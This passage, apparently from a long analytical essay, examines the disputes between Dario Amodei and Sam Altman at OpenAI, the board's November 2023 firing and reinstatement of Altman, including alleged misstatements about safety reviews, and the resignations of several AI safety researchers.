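Nobody has reported that Dario called Brockman a danger to safety in that meeting. Other grievances were clearly about status. Dario was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast when Dario had contributed more to it. When Dario became vice-president of research in 2019, Altman promised the board that Dario would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario agreed to stop disparaging colleagues' projects that he thought would fail.

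### Microsoft and the first customers

The disputes most closely tied to safety came with OpenAI's first big commercial deals. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. During negotiations over a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, which could have made the promise impossible to keep. Amodei recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

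Amodei says that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember this. In Roose's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused to give up its veto, and Amodei suspected that Altman had conceded the point, or never raised it, to get the deal done. In both versions, Amodei believed Altman had lied to him, but about different things.

Safety staff had some power in these negotiations. Before OpenAI had begun to train GPT-3, Amodei's safety team feared that the model might reach AGI, and their fear delayed Microsoft's investment by months, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, and an executive who had seen that fear delay a billion-dollar investment might have taken the next warning less seriously.

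During GPT-3's private test, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers. He later said he had found a longer list, which Altman had not mentioned. Altman also suggested letting the rapper Kanye West, who was behaving erratically at the time, try the model, but Clark stopped it. Neither episode seems serious enough to split a company, but Amodei was by then keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him.

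### The breakdown

A few months after Amodei's promotion, Altman summoned him and his sister to a conference room. He said that they were scheming against him and had been urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela fetched her, and she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. Altman has since said that this isn't quite how he remembers it and that he accused them only of "political behavior".

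In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. Altman, who had seen the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". She answered it point by point, and the argument grew so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw what he had written.

The Amodeis were also difficult colleagues. According to Z Finance, Dario made much of his team's code and many of its chat channels private, wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection, and handed out printed copies. He worried that some research could be dangerous if it spread, but a manager trying to gain power would have done much the same. One former colleague told Roose that Dario won arguments by declaring his own position morally right, "because of safety", which infuriated people on other teams. Another person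 thought Dario's outbursts were useful because without them Altman would do something new and reckless within a day.

### What Amodei asked for

Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei refused to work with Brockman and insisted on reporting directly to the board. One of the directors was Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, so Altman had a reason to see this as a bid for power even if Amodei meant it as a safeguard. According to Roose, Amodei also demanded that the safety team be able to veto product launches. Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped to push him into a compromise. The seven had already set up a secret chat channel called BATNA, short for the business-school term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement."

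Amodei wanted to change who had authority over whom. His publicly known conditions did not include more compute or staff, though Leike's Superalignment team later complained about a shortage of chips.

In a memo written during his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei described two types of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

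The memo is the best evidence that the two sides also disagreed about priorities. Amodei would have clashed with a chief executive who wanted the opposite mix even if both were honest. But the numbers are hard to apply, because a lab could spend three-quarters of its money on computers for customers while most of its staff worked on safety. Amodei also wrote the memo when he was about to leave, so it may have been partly a plan for the new company. The following year he imagined Anthropic as a safety research lab of about 50 people.

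In public, Amodei has emphasised trust more than products. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the group had not left because of the Microsoft deal or because it opposed commercialisation, and that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said his concern was whether a lab did so carefully and honestly, and that leaving with people he trusted was more productive than continuing to argue with someone else's vision. In a June 2026 interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), he also called trust the basis of cooperation between AI companies.

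### Resource, personal or political?

The table gives the explanation that fits each incident best, along with what else was involved.

| Incident | Best fit | Also involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 layoffs | Personal | Dependence on one donor |
| Selling AGI to governments | Political | The need to replace Musk's money |
| Promises about who was in charge | Political | Doubts about Altman's honesty |
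| Keeping Brockman off the language project | Personal | Control of the lab's most important research |
| Credit and promotion | Personal | Influence over the company's direction |
| Microsoft's power to block mergers | Resource | Who could end up controlling AGI |
| Accusation of plotting | Political | Doubts about Altman's honesty |
| 2020 peer reviews | Personal | Whether Daniela's procedures were safeguards or a way to get power |
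| Amodei's conditions for staying | Political | His refusal to work with Brockman |

Only one incident fits the resource view best, and it was about money for the whole lab, not how to divide computers between safety and products. Amodei was also unlikely to have suffered from a shortage of computers for safety, because he ran some of the research that safety work would have had to compete with. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page paper, *Big Blob of Compute*, arguing that machine intelligence depends essentially on scale, and he went on to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

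The line between personal and political conflict is much less clear. Amodei thought OpenAI might build a system more capable than any person, and whoever ran the company would then have a large say in what that system did. On that assumption, the chief executive's honesty is a safety issue, whereas at an accounting software company it would be a management issue. Amodei wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He may have written this because he had a grudge, because he saw Altman as the weakest part of a safety plan, or both.

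Some evidence goes against a purely personal explanation. A feud with Brockman could explain why Dario and Daniela left, but it explains the other five founders' departures less well. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked on predicting how models improve with scale, suggested taking the safety-minded staff and starting a company. Friendship probably helped, since Dario's circle was close enough to have a nickname, "the pandas". But Sutskever, whom Dario had wanted out of power in 2018, came to distrust Altman for similar reasons by 2023, so Dario's temperament can't be the whole explanation.

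In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind, which belonged to Google. He was apparently willing to work for a very large company if he trusted the people in charge, which also makes it hard to argue that he simply objected to profit.

### Who benefits from each account

Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as the safer lab, a strategy its staff call the "healthy alternative", so it benefits if people believe its founders left OpenAI on principle. OpenAI benefits if people believe they were ambitious executives who lost a power struggle and came up with a noble reason afterwards. According to 龙, some OpenAI employees privately call the Amodeis power-hungry hypocrites who warn about AI while speeding up its development.

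Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, so her account is harder for either side to control. But each side had reasons to share some stories and withhold others. The Obama meeting makes Amodei look petty, and the conference room scene makes Altman look dishonest.

While negotiating the split, which they called "the divorce", both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. Much of the detail emerged only in 2026, when the two companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had more reason to care how they looked. Amodei's notes are older, but he wrote them as a private list of complaints, and Altman kept no comparable record that we know of. The emails are more reliable because each writer wanted something from recipients who could answer back. In December 2017 Amodei was trying to stop a sale of AGI to rival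 powers, and in November 2019 Altman was assuring the board that Amodei would get equal publicity.

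## Why did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman in November 2023?

In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a record of Sam Altman's alleged deceptions, much like the one Amodei had kept. The board fired Altman on 17 November, but by 21 November it had agreed to take him back.

The directors said they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. Some of his alleged false statements were about safety reviews, so people still disagree about whether the board fired him over safety.

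### What the board was for

OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business. Their duty was to its mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, whereas most company directors answer to shareholders. When OpenAI (2023) announced the firing, it said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance that mission and preserve the company's charter. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI, so they would not lose money by stopping a profitable launch.

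Board members Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley also had other jobs. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. They depended on OpenAI's managers, above all Altman, for most of what they knew about the company's models.

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan describes testing GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before its release and discovering that OpenAI's board had not tried the model and did not know about ways to get around its safeguards. Nathan doubts that this episode led to the firing. The directors could have asked for a demonstration, so Altman was not solely to blame for what they didn't know.

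### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision on Friday, made Mira Murati interim chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman as board chairman. Brockman quit, and several senior researchers left later that day.

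Before the firing, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell up to $1 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets said the departures had thrown the sale into doubt.

Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership under the proposal. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and sounded excited, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as the director who liked it most.

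By Sutskever's account, the merger was proposed after the firing, so it is better evidence of how the directors handled the emergency than of why they created it. The merger would have brought the people who left OpenAI in 2020 back to run it, but that alone doesn't show that the whole crisis was a takeover by people worried about safety.

Altman spent part of Sunday at OpenAI's office negotiating his return. He reportedly wanted the board to resign and clear him of wrongdoing, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI board names Emmett Shear interim CEO as Altman reinstatement attempt fails*. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI.

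Within days, more than 750 employees signed a letter to the board threatening to take up that offer. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. The directors gave in on Tuesday. OpenAI announced a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Shear, who had been in charge for about 72 hours, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" with the result (Fortune, 2023).

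The letter shows that Altman had his staff's support, but it is poor evidence about whether he had misled the board. The directors had given employees almost no reasons for the firing, and many employees stood to lose a chance to sell their shares. Sutskever had much more at stake, with $4 billion in vested shares according to techyes (2026), although he testified that he was not worried about losing them.

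Sutskever had another reason to sign. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but he was sure this wasn't one.

### What people said that week

The board said in its announcement that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. On Sunday the board added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Sutskever was a little more specific at a staff meeting, suggesting that the board had acted to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefited everyone. Platformer reported that some employees took this to mean the company was moving too fast.

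Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in a memo that Saturday that executives had spoken to the board several times. The memo is printed in full in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). He said the decision had nothing to do with the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communication. Lightcap needed to reassure customers and investors, and the memo served that purpose.

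Shear is a better witness because he had publicly supported slowing down work on advanced AI and had less reason to hide a safety motive. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reproduces a statement in which he said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He wrote that the directors had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He also wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

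His statement makes it hard to believe that the directors fired Altman to stop a particular launch, but it doesn't rule out a less direct safety concern. The directors could have had no objection to any model and still thought they couldn't trust what Altman told them about it.

A private message points to the political view. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, according to Field's account of the trial exhibits. Murati told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and didn't want his "hand on agi". She was summarising other people's views, and by then she hoped Nadella could reverse their decision. But she wrote this the same night, to someone who needed accurate information. If she understood the directors correctly, they saw Altman as the wrong person to control a very powerful technology.

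The directors could have prevented much of this guesswork by explaining why they fired Altman. Drawing on Hagey's reporting, the blogger thezvi says in *OpenAI #12* that they kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. This hurt the directors, because Murati soon turned against them. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had also tried to pressure her during the crisis with what she considered an intimidation tactic.

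### Sutskever's memo

The main document behind the firing was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He wrote it after someone, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support what he had been telling the independent directors. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". A second memo criticised Brockman.

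Much of the longer memo is about management. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to thezvi, Altman had promised each of them control over the direction of research, and OpenAI lost months of work because of the confusion.

In the memo, Sutskever also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Although Sutskever had come to share Amodei's distrust of Altman, he thought the demands were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright.

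The memo's weakness is how much of it came from one person. Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had got most or all of the screenshots from Murati. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then went through what he had done to check her information, and the answer was very little:

- The memo says that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this and attributed it to Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap.
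- It says that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. Sutskever didn't ask Brockman about this either, because "it didn't occur to me".
- It accuses Altman of misreporting what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about a safety review. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the review took place.

The memo suggested other people for the directors to interview, including Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research. Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had interviewed them. He told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned no facts that changed his view.

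The memo could still be accurate despite these admissions. A screenshot of Altman's own message is evidence no matter who took it, though the person who chose it may have left out the messages that followed. But the memo should not count as dozens of independent complaints, because much of it is Murati's case against Altman, to which Sutskever added his own experience and reputation.

Murati had made part of that case to Altman more than a year earlier. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she complained of "constant panic" and wrote that OpenAI's approach was to "do everything" and do it fast, because people kept changing its priorities. She wrote that the company's main goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman's position was that how they got there didn't matter. The document is stronger evidence than her recollections at the trial, because Altman could have answered it at the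 time. It also shows that commercial pressure was part of the problem, though she was complaining about chaos and being bypassed, not about danger.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that he had waited for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". This explains why complaints that had built up over years led to a firing in a particular week in November. It doesn't show that his complaints were a pretext, because anyone who wants to remove a chief executive has to consider whether the board will vote for it.

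### Three safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the deployment safety board, that reviewed models before release. It was not very rigorous. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). But it was one of the few formal checks OpenAI had, and three of the complaints against Altman were about it.

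In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) covers the same episode and lists concerns about AI safety among the reasons the board lost trust in him. The two summaries of Hagey's reporting differ slightly on who was to blame. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* attributes the test to Microsoft and faults Altman only for not telling the board, while thezvi writes that Altman allowed the test.

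The third complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's video deposition about it. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure that the deployment safety board reviewed the model.

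| Episode | Complaint about Altman | Main evidence | Did the committee review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions to GPT-4 | Told the board that all three had approval | Hagey's account of what Toner found | It approved one of the three |
| Test in India | Did not tell the board | Hagey's account | Not before the test |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Told Murati that lawyers had exempted it | Murati's sworn testimony | Yes, because Murati insisted |

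The evidence is strongest for the GPT-4 Turbo incident, but even there it leaves some doubt about Altman's intent. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or taken an offhand remark as a ruling. He could also have been careless about the three GPT-4 additions. But three such mistakes about the same committee are harder to attribute to bad luck than one would be, especially since each either made OpenAI look more careful than it had been or made it easier to skip a step.

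No public evidence shows that any of these episodes hurt anyone. Even thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, says that skipping the review of GPT-4 Turbo would not have been a crazy decision, and objects instead to the misreporting of the lawyer's opinion.

The resource view can explain why a chief executive would want to skip a review, since reviews take time and a launch date was coming, but it doesn't explain the false statement. Altman could have told Murati that the review wasn't worth the delay, and she could have argued with him. Murati ran research and product at the company and was under the same pressure, yet she sent the model through the review and OpenAI still launched it. In this case, at least, the company doesn't seem to have faced much of a choice between safety and its product.

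### Toner's paper and the balance of votes

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published an academic paper comparing how AI companies show they are serious about safety. In it, they praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot and criticised OpenAI. Altman wanted Toner off the board.

Sutskever also objected. He testified that he had found the paper strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He discussed Toner's place on the board with Altman and, at least at one point, supported asking her to leave. At an ordinary company, a director who publicly praised a competitor would expect trouble. Toner could reply that her duty was to OpenAI's mission, which doesn't require OpenAI to look better than Anthropic.

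According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board. In thezvi's view, this was the worst of the alleged lies and enough to justify firing him, because Altman was using it to change who supervised him.

Toner's seat mattered because the board had only six members. It had once had nine, but three of Altman's allies had left and nobody had replaced them. As far as Altman knew, he could probably count on Brockman and Sutskever, while the three independent directors were less certain. Without Toner, a possible 3–3 tie would have become a 3–2 majority for his side. He did not know that Sutskever already wanted him gone. When Sutskever joined the independent directors, they had four of the six votes.

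This was the most political of the disputes, though the paper was about safety. Some people at the time believed that safety campaigners on the board were trying to take over or wreck OpenAI, and the investor Peter Thiel had warned Altman of something similar at a dinner. thezvi says this is not why the board fired Altman, but thinks Altman's fear of it helps explain why he went after Toner. On that reading, Altman misled a director because he was worried about a safety faction, and the board then fired him for misleading people.

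### The WilmerHale review

Shear had promised an independent investigation and a full report. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him. According to the summary, worries about "product safety or security" did not lead to the firing, and neither did the speed of OpenAI's work or the state of its finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had not expected to destabilise OpenAI, but they had rushed the decision without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

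This is much weaker than an acquittal, though people often treat it as one, because a board may have good reason to fire someone without being obliged to. The summary doesn't say whether Altman made the false statements alleged in Sutskever's memo, and it doesn't mention the deployment safety board. It says that the old board's announcement, which called Altman "not consistently candid", accurately described the directors' reasons. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

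Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions, because OpenAI published no report. OODA Loop says the lawyers submitted a report, but OpenAI's summary mentions only briefings. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that the lack of public disclosure worried her "more than anything else" about the aftermath. She is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Still, if OpenAI had nothing to hide, it could have released more than a few paragraphs, perhaps with junior staff's names removed.

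In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that Altman's behaviour had made it harder for the board to uphold the company's mission, and that senior managers had privately described a culture of lying. They argued that self-regulation by AI companies could not withstand the pressure of profit. Toner also said in a podcast interview that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

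Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account, cited WilmerHale's finding about product safety, and said they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They also pointed out that ChatGPT had used a model that was already available.

Both pairs of directors may have described their own experience accurately. Altman had strong reasons to be open with the directors who had just replaced the ones who fired him, especially with the industry watching, so his behaviour in 2024 is weak evidence about what he told a different board in 2022. The former directors had lost their seats and wanted to justify a decision that had gone badly. The new directors had a good answer to the charge that releasing ChatGPT was reckless, but Toner and McCauley's complaint was that the board didn't know about the release.

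### What witnesses said in court

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission, filed in 2024, went to trial in April 2026. Axios reported that his lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The firing was useful to Musk whether or not it was relevant to his claim. Jurors saw much of this evidence as recorded depositions rather than live testimony.

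Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. She said he and Murati had strengthened the board's existing worries about Altman's honesty, resistance to oversight, and manipulation of board procedures. Fortune (2026) reported that McCauley also gave evidence.

Toner cited the launch of ChatGPT as an example of how little Altman told the board. She said she wasn't surprised to learn of it from screenshots on Twitter, because "I was used to the board not being very informed". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, supported her on this point, saying that the whole board had complained about the launch.

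Murati's evidence is the most puzzling because she said that Altman had lied to her about a safety review, but also that her criticism of him was "completely management related". According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she said her issue was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos". By her account, he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, told people what they wanted to hear, and put off controversial decisions. She said these problems continued after he returned.

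Yet Murati had wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She recalled that Murati had wanted the board to legitimise its decision and did not seem to understand that it needed her own support.

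Murati now runs a rival AI company, so she has some reason to make Altman look bad. But if that were her main aim, she could have said that he endangered the public, and she said he did not. Her criticism of him is more credible because other parts of her testimony help him.

The evidence involving Nadella is mainly about power. Murati texted him during the crisis and asked him to support OpenAI's staff publicly, so that the company wouldn't lose researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which terrified her because it sounded like complete control. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but by Monday morning Microsoft had more power than they did because it could offer jobs to his entire staff.

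Altman told the jury little new about the firing. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When Molo pointed out that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. Outside court, The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, and he said that was a better question for the directors.

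The jury took two hours to reject Musk's case on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

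So the jury did not decide whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether they were right to fire him, and a juror who believed all of Toner's testimony could have voted for the same verdict.

### Was lying about safety reviews a safety problem?

Murati's answer was no, and there is a good argument for it. The complaints cover far more than safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it and the arrangement was temporary. He also allegedly made conflicting promises about jobs and invented McCauley's opinion of Toner. A general habit of misleading people is a more likely cause than a plan to get round safety reviews, because he was accused of misleading people about so much else.

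But a personal habit can still make a company less safe if its safety rules depend on that person's word. Suppose a committee approves seven of every ten new features, and the directors hear the results only from the chief executive. If he always tells the truth, the directors can trust him whenever he says a feature was approved. If he also claims approval for one of the three rejected features, he will be right seven times out of eight. If he claims it for all three, he will be right seven times out of ten, and the directors will have learned nothing, because they already knew that seven in ten features pass.

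The directors would be in this position even if every rejected feature turned out to be harmless, because they couldn't know that in advance and the nonprofit board existed mainly to stop the company if it became dangerous. They believed Altman might not tell them if a later model was dangerous, but they didn't believe GPT-4 Turbo was. WilmerHale could therefore rule out product safety as the reason for the firing without contradicting Toner.

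This argument needs a limit, because it could otherwise turn any fault in a chief executive into a safety issue. Even rudeness to staff may cause a good safety researcher to quit. It seems fair to count only false statements about information that someone needs to decide on a launch, or about who gets to make that decision. The three safety reviews and the alleged lie about McCauley meet that test. The start-up fund and the promises about research jobs do not, although they gave the directors more reason to doubt Altman about the rest.

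If the trouble was that safety information passed through Altman, firing him looks excessive, because the directors could have asked the deployment safety board to report to them directly. They could also have questioned Kwon in an afternoon. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and he blamed the directors' inexperience.

The directors say they acted in secret because they did not think they could investigate Altman while he was still in charge. Sutskever expected him to make the discussions disappear, and Altman had recently tried to remove one of the people who would have investigated him. But that only explains the secrecy before the firing. The directors could have shown the staff their evidence about the safety reviews once Altman was out, but they did not, and by Monday most of the company had threatened to leave without having seen it.

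## What do resignations by safety staff prove?

Rosie Campbell worked on long-term AI risks at OpenAI and signed the letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023. She quit about a year later. She explained both decisions in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called her as a witness. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She left because OpenAI had closed her team and she saw nowhere else in the company to do the same work.

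Her signature could be read as support for Altman and her resignation as criticism of him, but her reasons were more specific than that. The same is true of most of the people who have left.

### Seven departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the company was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for it. He had begun to worry before the board crisis, and after it he felt that Altman and Brockman were "consolidating power", though he admitted that he could not see what happened behind the scenes. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

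Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. He left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence, and that he had already told the leadership much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He also wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree.

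Both men objected to limits on publishing. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. Brundage, who had helped write the publication rules, thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, but they had become too much for him.

Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced his exit in January 2025 and warned that labs racing to build AGI were taking a risky gamble with humanity.

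Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. He warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

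Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on making models more capable, not on safety. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic four months before he resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

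David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches (爱范儿, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI was sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care, and he wanted AI companies to copy the slow planning and layers of backup at nuclear power plants. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

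| Person | Left | Main stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, and its leaders were gathering power | Trust in leaders |
| Brundage | October 2024 | Freedom to publish, independence | Personal plans |
| Campbell | Late 2024 | No place left for her work | Resources |
| Adler | Announced January 2025 | The race to AGI is too risky | Strategy |
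| Sharma | February 2026 | None specified | Unclear |
| Coxon | September 2026 | The race pushes labs to cut corners | Strategy |
| Robinson | October 2026 | Launches come too fast for proper care | Strategy, and time |

None of the seven gave a shortage of chips as the main reason for leaving, as Leike nearly did. A bigger safety budget would probably not have kept Adler or Coxon, who objected to the race itself. Coxon also had no safety team of his own, so he had no team budget to defend.

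Robinson complained that when it comes to running a dangerous technology safely, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Neither the resource view nor the personal view covers this possibility, because a lab could have honest leaders and plenty of money and still lack the skill. Learning it would take time, though, and a lab that planned as carefully as nuclear plant operators do would launch fewer models.

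### Teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI closed three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI in less than two years. It closed Superalignment in May 2024 and AGI Readiness, the team that Brundage led and Campbell belonged to, that autumn. AGI Readiness's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest of the team was split among other teams. Some of its projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, moved its seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam resigned that July. He told staff that no single incident had caused his resignation and that he wanted to keep working on safe AI from outside a major lab, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

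Closing a team doesn't have to end its work. Kokotajlo himself said that some people from Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. A manager might also reasonably think that a separate team of seven is too far from the people who build the models to have much influence.

Campbell's testimony is evidence that some of the work did end. OpenAI offered her team other jobs, but about half left the company instead. She gave much the same reason in her 2024 farewell message to colleagues as in her testimony, so she did not invent it for Musk's lawyers. Her case is also harder to classify than the table makes it look. OpenAI was willing to keep paying her, so it had the money, but it wanted her to do different work. That decision reflects priorities as much as scarcity.

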